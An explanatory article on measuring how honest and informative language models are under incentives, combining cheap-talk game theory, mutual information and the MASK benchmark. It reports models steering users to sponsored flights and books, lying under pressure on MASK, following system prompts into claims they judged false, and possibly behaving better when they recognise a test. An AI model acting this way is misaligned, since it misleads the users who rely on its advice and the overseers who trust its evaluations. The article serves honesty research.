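# Measuring how honest and informative language models are, given what their incentives reward

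## Background: advice, incentives and shared information

People now ask language models which flight to book or which laptop to buy, and the company that runs the model often has a stake in the answer. The company's instructions, the model's training or the rule that grades the model's answers can reward something other than informing the reader well. Researchers who study honesty under such incentives estimate how much true information a model's messages carry, and calculate how much the incentives alone would lead a speaker to share. They are mostly interested in the difference between the two.

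Suppose a shop sells mattresses through a chatbot. The chatbot can read laboratory results that rate every mattress's quality from 0 to 1. The customer sees only what the chatbot writes, and then she decides how much to spend. Money is scaled so that the right amount to spend on a mattress of quality 0.6 is 0.6. The shop rewards the chatbot for larger purchases, but only up to a point, because customers who badly overspend return the mattress. For a mattress of quality 0.6, the chatbot's reward is highest when she spends 0.7.

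In game theory terms, the chatbot is the sender, the party that has information and sends a message, and the customer is the receiver, who reads the message and acts on it. The quality of the mattress is the state, ω, and her spending is the action, a. The bias, b, is the distance of 0.1 between the spending that suits her and the spending that the chatbot's reward favours. In the usual formulation, each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal, so the receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)² and the sender's is −(a − ω − b)². Saying that a chatbot "wants" something is shorthand for a payoff rule of this kind.

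Real systems can resemble the mattress shop. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model chose between recommending a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

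Recommendations like these can change what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people pick a book. When a search engine ranked the sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants chose one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot listed the sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did, so most of the increase came from the persuasive wording rather than the chat format. Only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any steering.

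### What talk can convey when interests differ

The chatbot's message is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The chatbot can write "0.7" as easily as "0.6", and the customer cannot check either number. The problem would change if the shop attached the laboratory certificate or bound itself in advance to a fixed disclosure policy. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) graduate course at MIT treats those as separate models, because hard evidence and commitment both change what a listener can safely believe. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) used cheap talk as the basis for their language-model benchmark in *Truthful AI Advisors*, reasoning that a model writes its advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to an externally verified policy. That seems right for most chatbots,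 though their messages are sometimes binding. Wu and colleagues recall that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates how much such talk can convey with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally is happiest in whichever job suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she prefers it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. In an intermediate case, Sally's ability is t and she would most like the employer to think it is t + b, because she wants the higher pay that comes with a somewhat inflated reputation but does not want a job she cannot handle. Some information then gets through, and less of it as b grows.

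Selling usually belongs in this middle ground. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes a buyer's adviser from a merchant's representative and notes that their interests often align when the product fits the buyer and can diverge when it does not. How much the buyer can learn also depends on what she is deciding. If the mattress customer had only been deciding whether to buy a single product, and the chatbot's reward had depended only on a yes, its best message would have been the same for every quality and she could have learned nothing from it. A second product can make advice informative even when the seller cares only about making a sale. In an example from Wolitzky, such a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better, because lying about that gains nothing. If the goods' values are drawn uniformly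 between 0 and 1, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off.

Economists predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Exact honesty is not an equilibrium in the mattress shop. If the customer believes whatever number she reads, the chatbot does better by writing 0.7 for a mattress of quality 0.6. If she learns to subtract 0.1, it does better by writing 0.8, and a larger discount would only lead it to exaggerate more. Credible messages are still possible because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can be meaningful without being precise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) had already shown that vague messages can be credible in equilibrium. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in, and the ranges are so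 wide that claiming the next one up would make the receiver's estimate higher than the sender wants.

There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender's messages have nothing to do with the state and the receiver sensibly ignores them. Farrell and Rabin find it an absurd prediction when interests coincide and both sides share a language. They also concede that people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than the theory predicts. The lack of questioning matters for chatbots because the theory assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, b, and allows for it. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored", and 55.5% of the group still chose one. The drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

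### Measuring the information in a message

To compare a model with a prediction of this kind, researchers need a unit for "how much gets through". Information theory supplies one. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone has said anything about it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit (with natural logarithms, the nat). If rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a single fair coin toss. Mutual information is the amount by which a message reduces that entropy on average:

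I(ω; m) = H(ω) − H(ω | m)

where H(ω | m) is the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has read the message m.

If a forecaster is right 90% of the time on both rainy and dry days, a listener who hears "rain" puts a probability of 0.9 on rain and 0.1 on dry. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so the forecast has conveyed 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits out of a possible 1. At 99% accuracy it would convey 0.919 bits, and at 50% it would convey none. A forecaster who is always wrong conveys the full bit to a listener who has noticed the pattern and reverses the forecasts.

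Accuracy and information come apart further in a dry climate. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "dry" every morning is also right 90% of the time and conveys nothing at all, because the message never varies. A perfect forecaster in the same place conveys only 0.469 bits, since that is all the uncertainty the weather had. Raw bits are thus hard to compare across settings, and researchers divide by the entropy of the state:

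normalised mutual information = I(ω; m) / H(ω)

Babbling scores 0 on this scale, and full revelation, where messages identify the state exactly, scores 1. The 90% forecaster scores 0.531 in the rainy climate, and the forecaster who always says "dry" scores 0 in the dry climate.

The mattress scale works the same way, except that quality is a continuous number and must first be divided into bins. Hasani Balyani and colleagues split the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins, which gives an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, when all qualities are equally likely. A chatbot that told customers only whether a mattress was in the upper or lower half of the range would convey 1 bit and score about 0.23.

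### Why the score needs a benchmark

Suppose a chatbot states the quality of every mattress exactly and scores 1. If b is zero, honesty also earns it the highest possible payoff, so the score shows little more than that it can read and repeat a laboratory result. If b is 0.1 and the customer acts on the true figure, honesty lowers the chatbot's payoff by b², or 0.01, on every sale. Only the second case is evidence that something other than the payoff rule shapes what the model writes, even though the messages are the same in both.

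Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret without an incentive benchmark, which is the behaviour, and the resulting score, that a payoff-maximising speaker would show under stated incentives. For the game above, Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated the normalised mutual information of the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias, b. It is 1 when b is zero, 0.529 when b is 0.01 and 0.183 when b is 0.12. A measured score of 0.5 would therefore mean something different in each case. With no bias, half the information has been lost for reasons unrelated to the payoff, such as the model misunderstanding the task or a researcher misreading its messages. With a bias of 0.01, the score is roughly what strategic play would produce. With a bias of 0.12, the model has revealed 2.7 times as much as the most informative equilibrium predicts.

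A score below the benchmark is less informative than a score above it. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, and there are usually other equilibria between it and the most informative one, so a low score may reflect either strategic vagueness or confusion. The benchmark is also not a standard for how a model ought to behave, since customers would presumably like a chatbot to give them more information than its payoff rule predicts.

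A benchmark for the behaviour that incentives reward can come from three sources. In a game with known payoffs, the prediction is an equilibrium, which the researcher can calculate because she chose the state, the bias and the payoffs. On a test with right and wrong answers, the prediction comes from the grading rule. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, guessing every time maximises the expected score. Where nobody knows the right answer, a scheme can score each respondent by comparing its answer with those of other respondents, and the prediction is the answer that scores highest under that comparison.

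Instead of these, many evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. A judge costs little to run and can rate almost any text. But a rating of 7 out of 10 for honesty is still a raw score, and to interpret it, someone has to work out what the speaker's incentives would have produced.

### Where the three strands come from

The game-theoretic strand began with speakers who had no reason to mislead anyone. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, recount how the philosopher David Lewis used the story of Paul Revere, who learned from lanterns in a church tower whether British troops were staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. Revere and the man signalling to him wanted the same thing, and Lewis asked how such signals come to have meaning. Wolitzky credits Thomas Schelling with observing in 1960 that talk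 works differently when interests are shared than when they are opposed. Crawford and Sobel studied the cases in between and found that a receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences get closer. Their model did not use bits, but *Strategic Compression and Transmission of Information* (2015), subtitled "Crawford-Sobel Meet Shannon", recast it in terms of information theory, which had conventionally given a message's encoder and decoder the same objective.

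Research on scoring rules begins with forecasts that can be checked against later events. It centers on proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the highest expected score for stating the probability they actually believe. Peer prediction extends the idea to questions that no later event will settle, such as whether a film or restaurant is good. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) considered ratings on sites like eBay and Amazon in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, published in *Management Science* in 2005. If a site paid raters simply for agreeing with one another, a buyer with an unusual bad experience would learn to keep quiet about it. The three therefore proposed paying each rater according to how well her report helps predict another rater's.

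## Choosing what to measure: true, honest or informative

People who call a statement "honest" may mean any of three things. A truthful statement matches the facts, an honest one matches what the speaker believes, and an informative one reduces the reader's uncertainty. If the mattress shop's chatbot reads a correct laboratory score of 0.6 and writes "0.6", its message is truthful, honest and informative.

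An answer can be true, honest or informative without being all three. If the laboratory mixed up its samples and the mattress really deserves 0.3, a chatbot that reports the laboratory's 0.6 is honest but wrong. A chatbot that read 0.6 but reported 0.3, to push the customer towards a more expensive mattress, would be dishonest but right by luck. "The quality is somewhere between 0 and 1" is true and honest, but useless. A chatbot that called every good mattress bad and every bad one good would be false and dishonest each time, but still informative to anyone who had noticed the pattern.

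In these examples the chatbot's "belief" is just the score in its records. It is much harder to tell what a model believes outside such a game, which is one reason researchers often measure information or accuracy instead.

### Five senders and one scale

Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and researchers score information in 20 equal bins, as before. The table adds a second measure, literal squared error, which is the average squared distance between the true state and a trusting reader's action. A trusting reader acts on the stated number or on the midpoint of a stated range. The figures are original calculations from these definitions, not results from a published experiment.

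| What the sender writes | Message when the state is 0.30 | Normalised information | Literal squared error | Literally true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | "0.30" | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The state plus 0.12 | "0.42" | 1 | 0.0144 | No |
| One minus the state | "0.70" | 1 | 1/3 | No, except at 0.5 |
| Which half the state is in | "Lower half" | ln 2 / ln 20 = 0.231 | 1/48, about 0.021 | Yes |
| "Between 0 and 1" | "Between 0 and 1" | 0 | 1/12, about 0.083 | Yes |

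The top three senders are equally informative, but a reader who trusted them would make errors of very different sizes. Someone who believed the inverted reports would have four times the squared error of someone who heard only "between 0 and 1". The sender who adds 0.12 never makes a true statement, yet leaves a trusting reader with a smaller error than the sender who truthfully names the correct half.

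The tie arises because mutual information depends only on how probable each state is once the reader has seen a given message. If a sender swaps every "0.30" for "0.42", and every other number for its own distinct replacement, the states that used to lie behind "0.30" now lie behind "0.42" and the probabilities are the same as before. In symbols,

I(ω; f(m)) = I(ω; m)

for any one-to-one relabelling f. (If f merges messages, as when a sender starts to round, information can only stay the same or fall.) A consistent liar therefore scores exactly as well as a truth-teller. The score measures what a reader who has learned the code could recover. It doesn't measure what a trusting reader will believe.

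Cheap-talk theory has the same limitation. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) point out in *Bayesian Bullshit* that the meaning of its messages is arbitrary, and that anyone can turn one equilibrium into another by changing how the receiver interprets them. An equilibrium in which "excellent" means "poor" leads to the same purchases as one in which it means "excellent". Mutual information therefore suits the theory well but is a poor way to detect lies.

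Researchers also have to apply the measure consistently. Hasani Balyani and colleagues binned the decoded action, which is the action taken by a reader who has learned from examples how a model's numbers relate to the truth. If they had binned the stated numbers instead, using the same bin width of 0.05, the sender who adds 0.12 would have scored about 0.79, because 0.12 is not a multiple of the bin width. A sender who adds 0.10, which is a multiple, would still have scored 1. The difference would have come only from where the bin edges fall. This matters in practice because the models in their experiments mostly announced the state plus their own bias.

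To learn a code, a reader needs past messages and the true states behind them. A regulator with a year of chat logs and the laboratory's results has this data, but someone who buys a mattress once a decade doesn't, so her outcome is much closer to the literal error. A chatbot can therefore have a high information score and still overcharge nearly everyone it talks to.

### What economists count as a lie

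To identify a lie, a researcher needs to know what the words mean and what the speaker believes. In 2020, Joel Sobel added a common language to cheap-talk models like the one he built with Vincent Crawford in 1982. Eilat and Neeman (2023) quote his definitions in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*. A lie is "a statement that the speaker believes is false", while deception is a statement or action that leaves the audience with incorrect beliefs.

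A lie doesn't always deceive. In Eilat and Neeman's example, Alice stands outdoors with Bob at midday and tells him that it is midnight. A chatbot can also deceive a customer with a true statement, such as "nine in ten customers keep this mattress", if the customer takes this as a sign of quality but the real reason is a steep return fee.

The sender who adds 0.12 deceives only readers who don't correct for it. Reporting "0.42" for a mattress of quality 0.30 is a lie whoever reads it, but a customer who knows to subtract 0.12 ends up with the right belief. Eilat and Neeman say that a 2009 model by Navin Kartik, in which lying lowers the sender's payoff, has equilibria with lying but no deception.

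Their own definition of deception compares the belief that a message produces with the belief it should have produced, given the strategy the receiver expects, rather than with the truth. Suppose a product is good with probability 1/3, a customer buys if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be good, and the seller gains 1 from any sale. If deception doesn't reduce the seller's payoff, the seller's messages convey no information. If it reduces the payoff by as much as it shifts the customer's belief, full revelation becomes an equilibrium, because a seller who passes off a bad product as good gains 1 from the sale and loses 1 for the deception.

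Raising the cost of deception further doesn't make the seller more forthcoming, because a speaker can be quite uninformative without deceiving anyone in Eilat and Neeman's sense. Even if the cost is infinite, the seller can commit to a policy of calling every good product "good" and half of the bad ones too. A customer who knows this policy and hears "good" believes there is exactly a 50% chance that the product is good, and buys it. Her belief is correct given the policy, so the seller has not deceived her. By calculation, though, normalised information has dropped from 1 to about 0.27.

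Srivastava and colleagues use a stricter standard. In their model, each message names a set of possible states. A message is an outright lie if the set excludes the true state, and a lie of omission if the set includes the true state along with others. By this standard, anyone who rounds a number is lying, which seems too harsh for everyday use. A sender who correctly names the half that contains the true state is also lying. But the standard clearly separates false messages from vague ones, and it classes all the coarse but informative messages in cheap-talk equilibria as vague.

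The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a bullshitter as a speaker who neither knows nor cares what is true, and thought bullshitters a greater enemy of the truth than liars. Srivastava and colleagues, who mainly study this kind of speaker, model him as a sender who doesn't know the state of the world. They find that the harm he does depends on what he wants.

Suppose advisers' ideal action is 0.2 above the customer's and they can say only "top" or "bottom". In equilibrium they say "bottom" only for states below 0.1, so "top" covers nearly everything and the customer learns little. Now suppose one adviser in ten knows nothing and prefers low actions, so he always says "bottom". The customer then responds to "bottom" with an action of about 0.24 instead of 0.05. This makes "bottom" more attractive to the informed advisers, who start saying it for states up to about 0.23. By the model's equations,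 the customer's average squared error falls from 0.061 to 0.054, even though a tenth of her advisers are making things up. If the ignorant advisers prefer high actions instead, she is always worse off.

The category matters for language models because they can answer fluently on questions where they have no stable view. Such answers may be false and harmful without being lies. The Bullshit Index tries to quantify this tendency by checking how closely a model's claims track its beliefs.

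### Measuring belief with MASK

Many tests that developers present as measures of honesty compare a model's answers with the facts. A model that knows more will do better on them, whether or not it would mislead anyone. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The test has 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private.

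Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers record what the model writes, then use separate, neutral conversations to find out what it believes. The leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, uses the example of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model answers the direct question three times. If the answers agree, the researchers ask two related questions, and if those answers are also consistent, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief.

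An LLM judge then converts the pressured statement and the neutral answers into values of the proposition ("was" or "was not" above 5% in the poverty example), and a program compares them. The response counts as a lie if they differ and as honest if they match, even when the belief is mistaken. Evasive responses and cases without a stable belief go into a separate group. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so there is no need to ask what the model believes. The same is true of the sender-receiver games.

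Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, the newest of them from early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. GPT-4o's answers to neutral prompts matched the facts 78.6% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain these rates. A single attempt also understates the problem, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the pressure prompts when the researchers ran each one ten times.

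They also found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The honesty result is less reliable than it looks, because a small model often has no stable belief to contradict. When the researchers excluded these cases, the negative correlation weakened, and on the ten-run version of the test it disappeared.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The leading models on Scale Labs' leaderboard scored about 96% in October 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had already reached 95%.

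Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate on MASK than for the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The model was more likely to follow system prompts that steered it into claims it had rejected under neutral questioning, such as that aliens built the pyramids or that the moon landing was a hoax. In its written reasoning, the model labelled the claims as false but went along with them, partly because they seemed "low-harm".

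### Can answers reveal beliefs?

A language model can lie only if it has beliefs, and some people doubt that it does. Ren and colleagues respond with a working definition, in which a belief is an answer that stays consistent across related questions when nobody is pressing for a different one. They add that larger models pass these consistency checks more often, and cite research in which a model that had encoded a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, used it across many prompts. A test based on this definition can show that a model contradicts itself under pressure, but it can't rule out a falsehood that training has made consistent. If a mattress company trained its chatbot to overrate its mattresses in every conversation, the chatbot would give the same inflated rating when asked neutral questions, and MASK would classify it as inaccurate but honest.

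Pressure might also change a model's belief instead of making the model hide it. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer. A model that is merely playing a part is a harder case. They adopt a definition of lying that requires an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the scenarios and don't test for it. Their defence, given in the announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, is that the scenarios are ones where people expect honesty and a false statement could mislead a user or an audience. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

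That supports the labels fairly well in general, but less well for requests to write disinformation, about half of which openly ask for the false claim. A model that complies is helping someone mislead others, but it may not be misleading the person who asked. The pyramid and moon-landing examples seem to raise the same problem.

The headline score is the share of responses that are not lies, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases and would score 86.9%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. But it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases, against 47.6% for Claude. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* asks why the leaderboard doesn't rank models by their share of honest answers. That ranking would be better for readers who want to know what a model will tell them. The same post warns that capable models may recognise a test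 and behave better in it. Ren and colleagues tried to make the prompts realistic, avoiding stock names like "ABC Company", but realism can only reduce that risk.

Small gaps between models also warrant caution, because the automated labels agreed with human ones in only 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, an open-source version of the test, lets users change the judge and the number of times they ask about a belief, so two published scores may not be comparable.

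Another approach is to look for signs of lying inside the model. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors for language models. Such detectors could catch a model whose neutral answers are also insincere. But their builders still need examples they are confident are lies, so this approach also requires a definition of belief.

### Matching the measure to the question

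MASK tests for false statements but not omissions, so a flight assistant that never mentions the cheaper ticket can get a perfect score. Anthropic separately tracks important omissions and false claims to have finished a task, and its results for Mythos 5.1 vary with the measure. The model did worse than its recent predecessors on MASK, but it made fewer false claims of completion in simulated conversations. On factual questions without access to sources, it gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also more incorrect ones, because it declined fewer questions.

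Accuracy is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's facts, and whether an error was sincere makes little difference to her. A company worried that its model will say things it "knows" to be false needs a belief-based test, preferably one that reports honest answers and evasions separately. If the concern is customers who take advice at face value, researchers should measure literal error or, better, what real customers do after reading the message.

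Mutual information is suitable for comparing a model's messages with its incentives because cheap-talk theory predicts which states a sender will group together, but not which words it will use for each group. MASK doesn't allow an equivalent prediction, because its prompts give the model a reason to lie without specifying a numerical payoff for lying. In a sender-receiver game, the researcher sets that payoff, and can report the literal error alongside the mutual information to show whether a reader would have had to decode the messages rather than take them literally.

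## Working out what the incentives predict

Once a researcher has set the sender's payoff, she can work out how much a purely self-interested sender would reveal. In the mattress shop example, every quality is equally likely and the bias, b, is 0.12, so the chatbot's reward is highest when the customer overspends by that amount.

Suppose the chatbot only ever writes "lower" or "upper", and the customer takes these to mean the two halves of the scale. She spends 0.25 or 0.75, the midpoint of the half it names. For a mattress of quality 0.45, the chatbot's ideal spend is 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it writes "upper". It does the same for every quality above 0.38. A customer who works this out will spend less, 0.19 after "lower" and 0.69 after "upper". But then "upper" brings her spending closer to the chatbot's ideal for every quality above 0.32. As each side adjusts to the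 other, the boundary between the two words falls to 0.29, then 0.275, and eventually settles at 0.26.

With the boundary at 0.26, neither side gains by changing strategy. The customer spends 0.13 after "lower" and 0.63 after "upper", the midpoints of the two ranges. For a mattress on the boundary, the chatbot's ideal is 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38. Both amounts are 0.25 away from that, so the chatbot does equally well with either message. It does better with "lower" for mattresses below the boundary and with "upper" for those above it.

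Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium in this family of games consists of ranges like these. The proof in Wolitzky's lecture relies on the fact that two messages can't lead to actions that are different but very close together. With the payoffs used here, different actions must be at least 2b apart. At the boundary between two messages, the sender's ideal is b above the boundary and halfway between the two actions. The reader hears the lower message only when the state is below the boundary, so her action is below the boundary too. The lower action is therefore at least b below the sender's ideal, and the higher action is the same distance above it. In the mattress shop, any two messages must lead to the same spending or to amounts at least 0.24 apart, which rules out precise numbers.

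### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any number of ranges. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, and let aⱼ be the reader's action after hearing that the state is in range j. At each boundary the sender must be indifferent between the neighbouring actions, so its ideal lies halfway between them:

tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁) / 2

Each action is the midpoint of its range, so aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2. Substituting this, and writing ℓⱼ for the length of range j, gives

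ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. Low claims can be fairly precise because a sender with an upward bias has little reason to make them falsely. The sender is more tempted to make high claims falsely, so those have to be vague.

The lengths must add up to 1. With N ranges, that means Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so the first length is

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

This has to be positive, which limits how many ranges can fit. The largest possible N is

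−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12, the expression equals 1.60, which rounds up to 2. A third range is impossible because the first range would need a length of −0.15. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is possible, and the sender's messages convey nothing.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues worked out the most informative equilibrium for each of the four positive biases in their benchmark. In the table, a side's loss is the average squared distance between the reader's action and that side's ideal action.

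| Bias b | Ranges | Boundaries | Normalised information | Reader's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.529 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.327 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.221 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

A reader who acts on the midpoint of a range of length ℓ has an average squared error of ℓ²/12. The state falls in that range with probability ℓ, so the reader's loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the ranges. The sender's loss is always larger by exactly b², because the reader's errors average to zero within each range, which leaves her action too low for the sender by b on average.

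The number of ranges can be a misleading measure of how much the sender reveals. At b = 0.08, the lowest of the three ranges covers only about one mattress in 75, and it disappears when b reaches 1/12, or about 0.083. The count then drops from three to two, but the customer loses almost no information. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose the count as their main test of over-revelation, with mutual information as a check. Mutual information seems better for small differences in bias because it changes gradually.

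The formulas also assume a continuous scale. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If b is 3/16, full revelation is not an equilibrium, because a sender who sees 0 can claim 1/4 and get an action 1/16 from its ideal instead of 3/16. But if b is below 1/8, claiming the next state up would overshoot the sender's ideal by more than honesty falls short of it, so full revelation is an equilibrium. A chatbot that rates products from one to five stars could therefore be perfectly honest because honesty serves its incentives. A researcher who applied the continuous formula to its ratings would mistake this honesty for over-revelation.

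Adding a second adviser can change the prediction even more. Blume and colleagues describe models in which two biased experts reveal everything they know, because the receiver can respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts both. In one-dimensional problems, some of these equilibria depend on the receiver holding implausible beliefs when the experts disagree. Still, the benchmark for a single chatbot doesn't apply to a customer who consults two.

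### From ranges to an information score

The information score for b = 0.12 starts with the uncertainty about which message the chatbot will send. It writes "lower" with probability 0.26 and "upper" with probability 0.74, which gives an entropy of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.573 nats

If researchers could record quality exactly, this would be the information in the message, since quality determines which message the chatbot sends. But the benchmark uses 20 bins, and the boundary at 0.26 falls inside the bin from 0.25 to 0.30. For mattresses in that bin, the chatbot writes "lower" a fifth of the time and "upper" the rest. The entropy of that split is 0.500 nats, and one mattress in 20 is in this bin, so the correction subtracts 0.05 × 0.500 = 0.025 nats and leaves 0.548. Dividing by ln 20, or 2.996, gives 0.183.

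The correction matters more when there are more boundaries. At b = 0.01, all six boundaries fall inside bins, which lowers the calculated score from 0.590 to 0.529.

The number of bins also affects the benchmark. The two-range equilibrium at b = 0.12 scores 0.220 with 10 bins, 0.183 with 20 and 0.124 with 100, even though the chatbot sends the same messages. The score falls because a finer scale has more uncertainty to resolve, and the two messages resolve only a fixed amount. Researchers should therefore use the same bins for the benchmark and the model they are testing, and scores from studies with different bins aren't directly comparable.

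### Choosing among equilibria

The table lists only the most informative equilibrium for each bias, but there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of ranges, down to a single range, which is babbling. At b = 0.01, the same payoffs therefore give seven different predictions.

Game theorists usually narrow down a list of equilibria by asking what the receiver would believe after a message that the sender never sends in equilibrium. Blume and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for cheap talk. Because messages don't directly affect payoffs, the sender can convey the same information as in any equilibrium while using every available message, which leaves no unsent messages to ask about.

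Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium, partly because both sides prefer it. At b = 0.12, moving from babbling to two ranges reduces the customer's loss from 0.0833 to 0.0352 and the chatbot's from 0.0977 to 0.0496. But both sides prefer it only on average, before anyone knows the quality of the mattress. If the quality turns out to be 0.38, the chatbot's ideal is 0.50, which is what the customer would spend if she ignored it. With two ranges she spends 0.63, so the chatbot would do better with babbling. A language model writes its message after it has seen the state, so its incentives may not depend on the average.

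In 2008, Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed another argument, which Wolitzky presents in his lecture. An equilibrium fails their test if a sender who sees the lowest possible state would rather prove it than send the equilibrium message. It seems natural that the sender could prove it, since nobody with an upward bias would falsely claim the lowest quality. In the two-range equilibrium, a chatbot that sees a mattress of quality 0 has no reason to reveal this. Its ideal spending is 0.12, and the customer spends 0.13 after "lower" but would spend nothing if she knew the quality. Under babbling she spends 0.50, which is much further from the chatbot's ideal than 0 is, so the chatbot would much rather reveal the quality and babbling fails the test. For the payoffs used here, only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes.

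These arguments make the most informative equilibrium a reasonable guess about what strategic players would do. Researchers can use that equilibrium as an upper limit even if they don't accept the arguments, because no other equilibrium of the game reveals more.

### What the sender expects of the reader

Any equilibrium benchmark assumes that the receiver allows for the sender's bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' neutral prompt includes the state, both payoffs, and the fact that the receiver will choose an action after reading the model's message. It doesn't specify whether the receiver will take the message literally, even though a self-interested sender's best strategy depends heavily on this.

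If the customer believes any number she reads, the chatbot's best message is the true quality plus 0.12, because she then spends exactly the amount its incentives favor. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) derives this best claim for credulous receivers and notes that the sender cannot go above the top of the scale. In the mattress shop, the chatbot therefore writes "1" for every quality above 0.88. Its average loss is b³/3, or about 0.0006, all from those mattresses.

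Now suppose an analyst studies a large sample of the chatbot's messages alongside the true qualities, and the customer acts on the analyst's estimates. If the chatbot adds 0.12 to every number, the analyst subtracts 0.12. The customer's average spending equals the average quality under any policy, so the chatbot can't raise it. Being vague only adds errors in both directions, which increase the chatbot's loss. Its best policy is to reveal everything, which leaves a loss of b², or 0.0144. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make the same point about their own decoder, which they fit to each model's messages. They call playing the equilibrium against such a decoder a "payoff trap".

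The two-range equilibrium applies when neither side commits to anything and each responds as well as it can to the other. The table compares the three cases for b = 0.12. The comparison and the figures in the top row are original calculations from the payoffs, using 20 bins for the information score.

| What the reader does | Sender's best strategy | Sender's loss | Reader's loss | Normalised information |
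|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the stated number | State plus 0.12, up to 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0132 | 0.96 |
| Learns the sender's whole policy and adjusts to any change in it | Reveal the state exactly | 0.0144 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-responds to a sender who best-responds to her | Two ranges split at 0.26 | 0.0496 | 0.0352 | 0.183 |

A payoff-maximising sender could therefore score 0.96, 1 or 0.183, depending on what it expects the reader to do. Pure self-interest produces the 0.96, even though that score is well above the equilibrium benchmark. The models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiments mostly announced the state plus their bias, so their high information scores are not evidence that they put honesty before payoff.

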